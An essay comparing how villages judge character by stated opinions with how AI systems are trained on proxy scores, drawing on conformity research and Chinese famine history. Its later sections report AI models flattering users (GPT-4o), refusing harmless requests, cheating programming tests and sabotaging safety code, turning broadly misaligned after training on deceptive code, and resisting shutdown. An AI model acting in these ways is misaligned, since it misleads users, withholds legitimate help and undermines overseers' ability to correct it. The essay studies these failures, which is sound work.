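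The villagers hear only what people profess to believe, so they rank Martin first and Hugh a close second, and Ruth fails. What people profess predicts good conduct only if they say what they think and act on it. Martin lies about what he thinks. Hugh is sincere but doesn't act on his beliefs, like Huckleberry Finn when he protected Jim against his own principles. A perfect lie detector would expose Martin, but Hugh would still pass and Ruth would still fail.

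### Reading character from opinions

People often treat moral disagreement as a sign of bad character. *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others* (Bauman and Helzer, 2023) traces this to how people experience their own moral beliefs. These feel more like facts than tastes, and people think everyone should accept them, regardless of culture or position. Someone who disagrees therefore seems to have a flaw that circumstances don't excuse.

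Bauman and Helzer describe a 2005 experiment in which students expected to meet another student who strongly supported abortion rights. A researcher showed each participant into a room where a bag and jacket lay on one chair, asked the participant to take another chair from a stack, and later measured the distance between the two chairs. Opponents of abortion sat further away the more they regarded it as a moral issue, while supporters sat closer the more they did so. This held after the researchers allowed for the strength of the students' attitudes in other respects. But the distance between chairs shows discomfort, and people can feel uncomfortable with someone without thinking them wicked.

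Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested whether political agreement affects judgements of a skill that has nothing to do with politics. American participants learned by trial and error which coloured shapes were "blaps". Between shapes, they agreed or disagreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would interest young people in politics. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four "sources", which they believed were earlier participants but were actually computer programs. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one source classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, which is no better than guessing.

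The 97 participants who could tell which sources shared their politics then classified 120 more shapes. For each shape, they could look at the answer from one of two sources. They had been told that good performance could earn them a bonus.

| Source | Rated competence at shapes (0–100) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees on politics, 80% accurate | 75 | 33% |
| Agrees on politics, 50% accurate | 69 | 30% |
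| Disagrees on politics, 80% accurate | 63 | 24% |
| Disagrees on politics, 50% accurate | 56 | 13% |

If participants had no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time. Accuracy raised a source's competence rating by 6 or 7 points. But political agreement produced a larger halo effect, raising the rating by 12 or 13 points and leading participants to consult the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate opponent.

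The participants had seen each source classify only 20 shapes. The researchers had decided at random which shapes were blaps, so there was no rule to learn and no way to judge a source's reasoning. A longer record might have weakened the effect. The preference for the like-minded guesser over the accurate opponent was also only just statistically significant, although Marks and colleagues report that their results replicated in a second sample.

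Political disagreement also distorts beliefs about opponents' morality. *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, 2024) reports eight studies of the "basic morality bias", the tendency to overestimate how many political opponents approve of obvious wrongs. In Scientific American's *People Overestimate Political Opponents' Immorality*, three of the researchers describe asking more than 600 Democrats and Republicans whether they approved of six wrongs: marital infidelity, cruelty to animals, embezzlement, cheating on taxes, wrongful imprisonment and viewing child pornography. Fewer than 5% approved of any of them, with no notable difference between the parties, yet participants guessed that about 23% of their opponents would approve. People still overestimated when they were paid to be accurate, so they probably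 weren't just insulting the other side.

An evaluator who used party membership to screen out people who approve of embezzlement would therefore learn almost nothing. But the survey recorded only whether people said they disapprove of embezzlement, as most embezzlers presumably would, so it doesn't show that members of the two parties behave equally well.

Puryear and colleagues also found that participants who learned that a single opponent condemned such wrongs became more willing to work with opponents and much less inclined to dehumanise them, for example by agreeing that they lacked self-restraint, "like an animal". Nearly everybody condemns tax fraud, so learning that someone does would normally reveal little about them. It made a difference here because participants had started with such a low opinion of the other side.

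### Punishing a dissenter

Martin's lie is a plain case of adversarial Goodhart, since he exploits the rule to reach his own goal. People who profess opinions they don't hold may also attack those who speak honestly. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy tested this in a wine-tasting experiment in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009).

Students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle and graded them from A to F. The researchers had added vinegar to the third cup. Before giving their own grades, the students saw those of four other tasters, whom the researchers had simulated on a computer. These four praised the first cup and mostly graded the second, which held the same wine, below the one with vinegar. After the student's turn, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with them and gave the first two cups the same grade.

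Of the 51 students with usable results, 27 conformed to the majority by grading the second cup below the first. All the students then graded the other tasters' ability, some publicly and some in private. Students who had conformed graded the dissenter below the majority if their grades were public, but above the majority if they were private. Students who hadn't conformed favoured the dissenter in both settings.

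Willer and colleagues use the term "false enforcement" for publicly enforcing a norm that one privately rejects. They think people who conform under pressure worry that others can tell, and criticise dissenters to look sincere.

A second experiment, with 76 students, used a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as deliberate nonsense. The researchers attributed it to a distinguished Harvard philosopher. On a scale where an A is worth 4, students gave it an average of 1.56 in private and 2.73 after seeing four others praise it. Those who joined in the praise graded a lone critic lower than the other admirers in public, but about the same in private.

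Some of the 27 wine tasters may have honestly preferred the first cup, since another 11 students preferred the second. But that wouldn't explain why conformers judged the dissenter differently in public and in private. The samples were small, and the students chose whether to conform, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters instead praised the vinegar wine and criticized an untainted one. The students ignored them, rating the untainted wine 3.83 and the vinegar wine 2.78. Willer and colleagues suggest that when pressure is mild, people may falsely enforce a norm only if they have some doubt about the truth. Political and moral questions usually leave more room for doubt than the taste of vinegar does, and the penalties for dissent can be far worse than a bad grade for wine tasting.

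### How a few believers can start a cascade

In earlier work, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor’s Dilemma*, had modelled a whole population of people who behave like this. Their simulation has 1,000 people. A handful are true believers in a norm and always comply with it. The others privately oppose it, each with a strength of conviction *S* between 0 and 0.38. Let *P* be the share of a person's neighbours who are enforcing the norm, minus the share who are enforcing the opposite. An opponent of the norm complies with it if

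*P* > *S*

and starts pressing others to comply if

*P* > *S* + *K*,

where *K* is the extra cost of enforcement, set at 0.125.

Everyone has eight neighbours. An opponent who lives next to three believers, all enforcing the norm, faces a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. That is enough to turn any opponent with a conviction below 0.25, about two thirds of them, into an enforcer. Each new enforcer adds to the pressure on people further away who have no believers next to them. In the end nearly everyone enforces the norm, and the believers can stop enforcing it because nobody is left to correct.

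Five believers could start a cascade if they lived close together, but not if they were scattered at random. When everyone could observe everyone else, a cascade required believers to make up about a third of the population. Links between distant neighbourhoods also made cascades less likely, because people with more varied contacts feel less pressure from any one cluster. Adding an equal number of fanatical opponents made no difference.

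The researchers built false enforcement into the model as an assumption and chose its numbers, so the model shows only that a village could be nearly unanimous in condemning the fence while most people privately wanted one. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's wishes in public because of social pressure. Centola and colleagues cite Kuran's account of the Soviet Union, where people feigned support for the regime partly because they feared being denounced by neighbours who seemed enthusiastic but were pretending too. Such support can vanish quickly, because once a few people say what they think, it becomes safer for others to do the same.

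People can misjudge one another in this way without living under communist rule. Centola and colleagues also cite research showing that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated how many other whites supported segregation.

### When zeal looks suspicious

Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that attacking a dissenter often fails to convince others that the attacker is sincere. This is to be expected if people know that fakers attack dissenters too. They quote a memoir of China's Cultural Revolution in which Maoists compare the members of an advisory body to radishes, red on the outside and white inside.

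Kim and Zuckerman Sivan expect people to become suspicious of a critic when two conditions hold. First, everybody knows that there are hidden dissenters and that anyone might face a believable accusation. Second, the critic spoke up without being asked. The critic could usually have stayed silent and claimed not to have noticed the offence, so an observer wonders why they bothered to speak. Giving an opinion doesn't seem odd when somebody has asked for it.

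They tested this online with stories about college students discussing alcohol on campus. Participants thought a critic was sincere if someone had asked for the critic's view, but grew suspicious if the critic volunteered it in a setting where people had reason to hide their opinions. This may explain why enforcement looked sincere in a third study by Willer and colleagues, where everyone the participants judged had been asked to evaluate the others.

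Kim and Zuckerman Sivan think that such requests are rare in ordinary life, and that norms may often go under-enforced because people are afraid of looking like fakes. This is a good reason to doubt that cascades of false enforcement are common, but it applies less to organisations that test their members' opinions, because they can make the request themselves. If everyone at a meeting has to comment on an accused colleague, members who denounce the colleague seem to be just answering a question, while those who stay silent seem sympathetic to the accused. Being suspicious of members who volunteer criticism also doesn't help an evaluator find the fakes, since sincere believers volunteer it too.

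### Loyalty oaths in California

American institutions have also used tests of opinion. In 1949, the University of California began requiring its staff to swear that they were not members of the Communist Party. The following year it dismissed 31 academics who refused, though none was accused of being a Communist. In 1952, California's supreme court ordered the university to reinstate them.

Some oaths also require people to swear that they are sincere. Willer and colleagues note that in 2009 University of California employees still had to promise to defend the Constitution and certify that they did so "freely, without any mental reservation". The certification is meant to ensure that people believe what they profess, but it is only another profession, and anyone prepared to lie about defending the Constitution can also lie about being sincere.

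A made-up case shows how such a test can go wrong. Suppose that 100 of a university's 10,000 employees are disloyal. Most of them don't mind lying, so only 5 refuse to sign. Among the 9,900 loyal employees, 1% refuse on principle, which makes 99 people. Disloyal employees are five times as likely to refuse, so refusal is a sign of disloyalty. Yet 99 of the 104 people who lose their jobs are loyal. The disloyal share of the staff falls only from 1% to 0.96%, and the university has lost some of the people least willing to say what they don't believe.

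An oath may still be useful because it makes a later lie easier to punish and may deter an applicant who is disloyal but unwilling to commit perjury.

### Inflated harvests in the Great Leap Forward

Under Mao Zedong, Chinese officials had to show loyalty through their work as well as their words. He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, describe how this came about. Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party under the "hundred flowers" policy and was surprised by how much he received. In June 1957, the party began the Anti-Rightist Campaign against the critics. By the end of the campaign in 1958, the party had branded nearly half a million people as rightists. Many lost their jobs and went to labour camps. A main reason for the label was criticism of official policy, especially the taking of grain from farmers.

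Mao then launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise agricultural and industrial output quickly. Local officials competed to announce spectacular harvests, which people called "satellites". Reported national grain output exceeded the real figure by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959. The central government wanted 80 to 90% of the surplus that officials claimed, so their reports also determined how much grain each area had to hand over.

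Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes of grain, its people need 70, and the state takes 85% of the reported surplus. If officials report the harvest honestly, the surplus is 30 tonnes, so the state takes 25.5 and leaves 74.5. If they report 150 tonnes, the surplus appears to be 80, so the state takes 68 and leaves 32, less than half of what people need to eat.

Officials who had exaggerated couldn't easily admit it, so they accused farmers of hiding grain and searched their homes. Between 1957 and 1959, the grain the state took rose by 40% while output fell by 13%. About 30 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961. Officials under the later petition rankings also improved a figure instead of the situation behind it, but here the false figures led the state to take people's food. Misguided farming methods, as well as displays of loyalty, contributed to the famine.

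Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure how much officials' incentives mattered by comparing provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members. Alternate members had much less status and power, and so more to gain from promotion. Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members had about 3% higher excess procurement and about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. They attributed 16.83% of the excess death rate to political rank alone, and argued that ambition explained the pattern better than ideology or personality did.

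These estimates are no longer safe to use. In 2023, the editors of the *American Political Science Review* published an expression of concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, warning that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. Kung and Chen may have described some of their statistical models inaccurately and compiled or calculated some indicators incorrectly. They told the journal that the original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis. The editors referred readers to two 2014 papers that discuss the problems, one of them by Yang, Xu and Tao.

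*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compares leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. Near that line, the gap in grain procurement was three times the average gap between all full and all alternate members. This fits the idea that people close to promotion try hardest. But China had fewer than 30 provinces, so there can't have been many leaders near the line, and Kung, who did the reanalysis, also co-wrote the original article that is in doubt. The effect of ambition is plausible but still poorly established.

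### The effect of the purge

He and Wu studied fear instead of ambition, and compared counties, which are far more numerous than provinces. They used local histories to find how many people were purged in the Anti-Rightist Campaign in 1,389 counties, an average of 180 per county. They then tested whether grain extraction and deaths rose more during the Great Leap Forward in counties with larger purges. They counted extraction as excessive if it left less than 165 kilograms of grain per person per year, about the minimum for subsistence.

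A county at the 75th percentile, with 226 purge victims, was 11 percentage points more likely to suffer excessive extraction than a county at the 25th percentile, with 55. The predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand people in the first county and 26 in the second. Normal rates were between 10 and 13, so the purge explains only a small part of the famine, but 2 extra deaths per thousand is a great many people in a country the size of China.

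Harsh local leaders might have caused both the purges and the extraction. To test for this, He and Wu looked separately at counties whose party secretary had changed after the purge, and still found an effect. They also checked two earlier campaigns of repression that predated the state's grain policy. The severity of those campaigns had no significant relationship with extraction or deaths, as one would expect if officials were reacting to the punishment of people who criticised that policy.

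Another test uses the front line of the Chinese civil war. The Communists controlled the counties north of the line before 1949 and took those south of it later. Purges were larger just south of the line. Southern officials left farmers with more grain than northern officials did before the purge, but with less soon after it. Deaths in 1960 were also higher in the south. He and Wu treat the exact position of the line as an accident of war, which is reasonable. But the result also depends on the later takeover affecting the famine only through the purge. Southern counties probably had more officials from the previous government, who might have felt a need to prove themselves even without a purge.

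The direct evidence of loyalty displays is weaker. He and Wu collected 1,888 announcements of high yields from the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. Officials in heavily purged counties were more likely to make such announcements, but the difference between the same two levels of purge was only about 2 percentage points a year. For one of the two measures of purge size, the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. He and Wu also couldn't separate the effect of replacing officials from the effect of frightening those who stayed. They think fear mattered more, because the purge removed a limited share of officials and victims were often chosen arbitrarily to fill quotas.

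Zeng and Eisenman (2018) found that counties where the party purged a larger share of people had lower levels of education and economic output until at least 2000. They attribute this to the loss of educated people, who were already scarce.

### The case for shared values

Preferring colleagues who share one's values can still be sensible. People who agree about the purpose of their work may need less supervision and spend less time arguing about what to do. Bauman and Helzer report that moral disagreement drives people apart and that agreement also draws them together, and activists rely on this when they look for like-minded recruits.

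Good evidence comes from Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, which studied US federal procurement officers, the civil servants who oversee government contracts. These officers generally keep their jobs when the president changes, so an officer politically aligned with one president may be at odds with the next. Contracts had larger cost overruns and longer delays when the officer in charge was politically misaligned with the president. A working paper version, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), puts the difference in cost overruns at 8% of the average overrun. If the average overrun were $100,000, the difference would be $8,000.

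Spenkuch and colleagues suggest that misaligned officers are less motivated to pursue the organisation's mission. The finding is more convincing because they compare the same officers under different presidents, which rules out fixed differences in skill or character. For the same reason, the result doesn't support treating political opinion as a measure of goodness. An officer whose contracts start to run late after an election probably hasn't become a worse person, and a president who dismissed every misaligned officer would remove people who might be highly motivated under the next one.

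Selecting for agreement also leaves fewer people to choose from. Suppose an employer has 20 applicants whose ability follows a bell curve, and can tell who is best. On average, that person will be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If only 10 applicants hold the required opinion, the best of them will average 1.54, and if only 2 do, 0.56. The employer should insist on the opinion only if sharing it is worth more than the ability lost, which is about a third of a standard deviation with 10 eligible applicants and 1.3 with 2. A group campaigning against the death penalty might well accept that loss when choosing a spokesperson. A village would have trouble justifying it when choosing a treasurer, because views on the pasture have little to do with keeping accounts.

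### When an opinion is informative

An opinion is a better guide to someone's behaviour when it is about that behaviour. If a candidate for treasurer sees nothing wrong with borrowing from the common fund without asking, the villagers should take this seriously, even if the candidate's record is clean, since the candidate may never have had the chance to borrow.

What people stood to gain by speaking also matters. Suppose that before the villagers announced their rule, 60% of honest people and 30% of dishonest people spoke against the fence. Hearing someone do so would double the odds that the person was honest. Once the post depends on it, perhaps 95% of both groups will speak against the fence, and hearing it will leave the odds unchanged. A statement that could harm the speaker remains better evidence. When Ruth tells a meeting of voters that she favours the fence, they learn that she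 will tell them things they don't want to hear, though they learn little about whether she is right. Even this would stop working if the village came to admire outspokenness for its own sake, because Martin could be outspoken too.

When people may be hiding their views, an evaluator can compare what they say in public with what they say anonymously, as Willer and colleagues did with the wine. If 90% of villagers condemned the fence in the square but half of them voted for it in a secret ballot, everyone would know to stop choosing treasurers by what candidates said about the fence, although the ballot couldn't identify which candidates were honest.

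## How far judging people resembles training an AI system on a proxy

A company that trains an AI system has much the same difficulty as the villagers. It wants the system to be good in many ways, can't write them all down, and so rewards something it can score. What goes wrong in training is a warning to people who judge character only if the same reasoning applies to both. The reasoning has four steps:

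1. The criterion omits qualities that matter.
2. The people judged, or the process that selects them, respond to the criterion.
3. Raising the criterion eventually costs some of the omitted qualities.
4. Nothing else protects those qualities.

The conclusion that pursuing the criterion eventually lowers overall goodness follows only if the loss grows until it exceeds the gain. Neth's condition of Actual Balance ensures that it does.

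### Training a model on approval

A chatbot begins as a model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. Next, the company has the model answer prompts, rates the answers using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The model's final behaviour depends on the weight of each signal.

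A made-up example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks about a hopeless business plan. A candid answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. If approval has a weight of *w* and quality has a weight of 1 − *w*, the totals are

candid: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattering: 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 6 + 3*w*

Flattery wins once *w* exceeds 1/3. Suppose *w* starts at 0.2, and the company considers two changes that would each add 0.1. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so both look safe when tested separately. Together they raise *w* to 0.4, and flattery wins. Training then magnifies the small lead. If the model flatters in 10% of such cases at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5, it will flatter in more than 86% of cases after ten rounds.

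Something like this seems to have happened with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It called this an early assessment, so the contribution of each change is uncertain.

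OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company followed the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

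This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as seeking human approval by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answers. Mencius's village worthies similarly pleased everyone without leading anyone to anything better.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the notice that announced the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people regret within a few weeks. But someone can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts them, so long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

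Experiments suggest that users reward flattery. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. The experiments measured people's intentions, which they may not have acted on, and companies have since replaced many of the models. The ratings are still worrying, because a company that trained a model on them would reward answers that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

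### What a better criterion can fix

A critic might say that approval was just a poor criterion. An evaluator could instead ask for a rating of overall goodness, which by definition leaves nothing out. AI companies already do something similar when they ask people which of two answers is better overall.

But a rating can reflect only what the rater notices. A villager who has to rate Ruth's overall goodness but remembers only her three quarrels will in effect rate the quarrels. Similarly, someone with no medical training who compares two answers about a drug may prefer the more confident one.

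Maier and colleagues argue that even a perfect criterion wouldn't be enough, because training never fully achieves the stated objective. They divide the shortfall into three errors:

total shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because any model of limited size can represent only some possible ways of behaving. Estimation error arises because the model learns from a limited sample of situations. Optimisation error arises because training ends before it finds the best model the data allow. None of the three can be negative, so they can't cancel out.

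Estimation error has a counterpart in moral education. A vision model trained on photographs of insects among leaves may rely on the leaves and fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. Similarly, parents can praise honesty only when they see it, so a child may learn to be honest only when somebody is looking.

Some gap between the criterion and goodness is therefore almost certain, but a small gap may never matter. It is hard to tell in advance where the criterion will break down, which is a good reason to be careful but doesn't show that dangerous gaps are common. Any reason to expect real harm has to come from the later steps of the argument.

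### Selection and imitation

A criterion's effect on a model is easier to explain than its effect on a village. Training changes the model directly, but adult character is hard to change and most villagers will never stand for treasurer, so a rule for choosing the treasurer might leave nearly everyone as they were.

Selection can have an effect even if nobody changes. If timid people win every election, the village will have timid treasurers, however brave everyone else is. But elections don't usually build on one another as rounds of training do. Suppose that 10% of candidates are flatterers and that an election multiplies their odds by 1.5, as each round of training did for the model. About 14% of the winners will be flatterers in both the first year and the tenth, because each election starts with a new group of ordinary candidates. The model passed 86% because each round of training began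 where the last one ended.

Selection among people can accumulate if the winners of one round are the candidates for the next. If a party has five levels of promotion, and each multiplies the odds that a member is a flatterer by 1.5, flatterers would go from about 10% of those at the bottom to about 46% of those at the top. Selection can also accumulate if people imitate the winners, like the young man who ignored the miller's short weights. A career in a large organisation therefore resembles AI training more closely than a single village election does.

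Neth gives two reasons to worry more about AI than about people. Companies apply a lot of optimisation pressure, which will probably increase as they use more computing power. A single system may also serve people all over the world. OpenAI's update, for example, gave everyone who used it the same flattering model, whereas a village that chooses badly gets one bad treasurer.

A criterion can also change the standards of the people who apply it. Maier and colleagues describe a version of this in AI called performativity, in which a system changes the world that supplies its training data. For example, a recommendation system's suggestions change what users do, and the developer then trains the next version on that behaviour. Villagers who have rewarded quiet for ten years might come to find any accusation shocking. They would then think worse of Ruth than they did at the start, though she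 had done nothing new.

### Needless refusals

The theorem about omitted features simply assumed that good qualities compete. AI researchers can measure one such conflict, between being harmless and being helpful.

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refused everything would be useless as well as harmless. Milder versions of this problem are common. For example, a programmer who asks how to "kill" a process, which means stopping a program, might get a warning about violence. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues created XSTest, a test that includes 250 safe questions of this kind. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright when it had standing instructions that stressed safety, and 14% without those instructions. Llama 2 is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of current refusal rates, but they show that pressure to be harmless can make a model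 less useful.

How many harmless requests a model has to refuse depends largely on how well it can tell them from harmful ones. Suppose it gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many harmless requests the model has to refuse to stop most of the harmful ones.

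| Distance between the two averages | Harmless requests refused to stop 95% of harmful ones | Harmless requests refused to stop 99% of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |

In every row, stopping more harmful requests means refusing more harmless ones, as the argument implies. But a model that distinguishes the two better can refuse fewer harmless requests and be just as safe. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic reported training filters to detect attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous information. The filters reduced the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

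If the villagers asked what each quarrel was about, they could likewise keep brawlers out of the post without rejecting Ruth. So what looks like a conflict between two virtues may arise partly because an evaluator can't tell cases apart.

Getting better at telling bad cases from good ones rarely eliminates false alarms, especially when bad cases are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. In the best case in the table, a model that refused 95 of them would also refuse about 925 harmless ones.

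### When one bad habit spreads

Rewarding harmony can reduce honesty only if one can rise while the other falls. Some research on language models suggests that moral traits may instead rise and fall together.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user wasn't warned about. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers in favour of AI enslaving humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training a model in one narrow bad behaviour makes it worse in general.

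If a bad habit can spread, perhaps a good one can too. Rewarding harmony might then also improve honesty, and the argument would fail at its third step. Some support for this comes from researchers at OpenAI, who found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse emergent misalignment.

Another of Betley's experiments makes the finding less reassuring. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class. Training on these examples didn't cause the general misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour seems to have come from deceiving the user.

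This matters because people and models often raise a score by deception. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat in programming exercises by passing the tests without solving the problems. In a separate exercise, it tried to sabotage code for safety research about 12% of the time. The model's other qualities declined because it earned the score dishonestly, not because they competed with the score for limited resources. Traits that move together may therefore protect a village if its people meet the criterion honestly, but make things worse if they cheat.

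Much of this may not apply to people. In Hartshorne and May's tests, honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another. A villager who learns to ignore the miller's short weights may stay honest about money for years. Even the model trained on insecure code gave acceptable answers to most of the questions.

### What else protects honesty

In ordinary life, people have many reasons to stay honest besides winning an election. A villager who lies may lose friends, be taken to court or feel ashamed. In Neth's model, a minimum level of honesty was enough to keep the poorer village from ending up worse off. The assumption that nothing protects the omitted qualities is therefore the least realistic part of the argument.

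But pursuing a criterion can weaken the protections. OpenAI had two safeguards against flattery, its main reward signal and its expert testers. The update weakened the reward signal, and the company overruled the testers because users liked the model. OpenAI fixed the problem only after release, by monitoring the model and withdrawing it within five days. The episode is good evidence for the first three steps of the argument, but only partial evidence for the fourth.

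Neth considers several ways to protect qualities that a proxy omits. An evaluator could use a set of proxies, although a quality that none of them registers would still be at risk. The evaluator could also keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare features by their sensitivity, the true value a feature adds per unit of resources it uses. In the village with 4 units of harmony and 2 of honesty, for example, resources add four times as much value when spent on honesty as when spent on harmony. If the proxy always tracks the most and least sensitive features, and everything else stays constant, resources keep moving to where they add more value, and the process ends in the best possible state. This result assumes Compactness. Neth objects that an evaluator would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that wouldn't need a proxy.

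Stopping early requires much less information. The evaluator only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse, and stops when they get worse. OpenAI's testers had roughly this knowledge when they said the model felt off, though they couldn't quantify it. The company has since committed to blocking a release on such grounds, even if the model's other results look good. A village could do the same if its elders grew uneasy about how quiet meetings had become.

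Early stopping has weaknesses too. Value may fall from the start, so that stopping comes too late to prevent a loss, and an institution may have legal or political reasons to continue. An AI system might also resist being switched off. Neth notes some evidence of such resistance in current language models, although it isn't clear how much of it is role-play. Maier and colleagues fear that strong optimisation will favour resistance, because controls that limit a system's freedom also rule out some of the ways it could get a high score. Their concern is with systems that act increasingly independently, and other researchers dispute that such a tendency is inevitable. The Chinese officials who intercepted petitioners similarly disabled a safeguard that threatened their scores.

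### Value capture

People usually know when others are judging them and can decide how to respond. Martin denounced the fence to get a house, without changing his mind about anything. The Californian academics who refused to sign a loyalty oath knew what the university wanted.

But people can also come to believe in the criterion, which Nguyen calls value capture. A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting that offers a simpler, usually numerical version of them, and the simple version takes over. Somebody who wants to be healthy becomes preoccupied with the step count on a fitness tracker. A researcher who wants to understand something starts to care mainly about citations, and a student about grades. Simple measures have an advantage because their clarity makes them easy to reason with and to justify to other people.

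Calling this a failure is puzzling, because a villager who sincerely values a clean record above everything else, and has one, is succeeding by his own standards. Nguyen replies that the new goal can destroy what made the activity worthwhile, as when people on social media stop trying to understand one another and compete for likes. Nguyen also argues that people should keep adjusting their values in light of their own experience, and that those who adopt a ready-made measure leave that work to whoever designed it. A simpler reply in the village's case is that the miller is still cheating his customers, whatever the villager thinks of his own record.

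Value capture and pretence can look identical while the reward lasts. If the village abolished the treasurer's salary and house, Martin would lose interest in the fence, but a man who had come to believe that good neighbours keep quiet would still ignore the miller, and might teach his children to do the same. Removing the reward therefore stops pretence, but it may have little effect on people who already believe in the criterion.

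Training resembles value capture more than it resembles Martin's pretence. Users' ratings had helped shape GPT-4o before the update came out, and the model then flattered people in conversations that nobody rated. Ignoring later ratings wouldn't have fixed this, so OpenAI had to restore an earlier version. The resemblance is limited, because Nguyen's concern about handing over one's values assumes that the person already has values, and it is unclear whether a model does.

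A person's character also has many sources besides the criterion. Parents, friends, work and religion all affect how honest a villager is, and most of them have nothing to do with who becomes treasurer. A model also learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rates its answers. But a company can adjust the whole model to raise a score, and no village council has that much power over the villagers. Evidence from AI is therefore more useful for understanding how a criterion can do damage than for estimating how much damage it would do among people.

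### Putting one value first

Someone who accepts all this might still think that one value matters most. The political theorist Judith Shklar, for example, argued in her 1982 essay *Putting Cruelty First* that cruelty is the worst thing people do. She defined cruelty as deliberately hurting a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. The essay, which draws on the French essayist Montaigne, later became a chapter of her book *Ordinary Vices*.

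This is a priority rule for when values conflict, not a measure of overall goodness. Neither Ruth nor Hugh is cruel, so Shklar's rule gives the villagers no reason to prefer either as treasurer, and they would still have to consider honesty and courage. If absence of cruelty were the measure of goodness, Ruth and Hugh would be equally good, and the villagers would have no reason to compare their other virtues.

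Shklar also recognised that which vice people rank worst has consequences. People who think it is hypocrisy, for example, may excuse someone who is openly cruel because at least he isn't pretending. Ranking cruelty worst has its own dangers, including a temptation to idealise victims.

A priority rule can turn into a single measure if evaluators apply it too finely. Suppose the villagers compare candidates by cruelty first and use honesty only to break ties. If they count only serious acts of cruelty, most candidates will tie at zero and honesty will usually decide the election. If they instead score cruelty from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1, and the scores of 20 candidates are spread evenly, candidates will tie for first place only about 1% of the time. Honesty will then hardly ever count, even though it is still part of the rule. A priority rule works best when the first value sets a standard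 that most people can meet and exceeding it earns no extra credit.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the code's "single overriding objective" is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. Microsoft hadn't yet used the code in training. It planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version to guide development from 2027.

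The draft sets limits that a model either respects or breaks. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), an analysis from a training firm, reports that the code ranks first, followed by the policies of the organisations that deploy a model, and then by users' preferences. Hennis also reports that a model must not hide its actions from human auditors, must stop at an agreed point unless somebody renews its authorisation, and must fail any task it can complete only by seriously violating the code.

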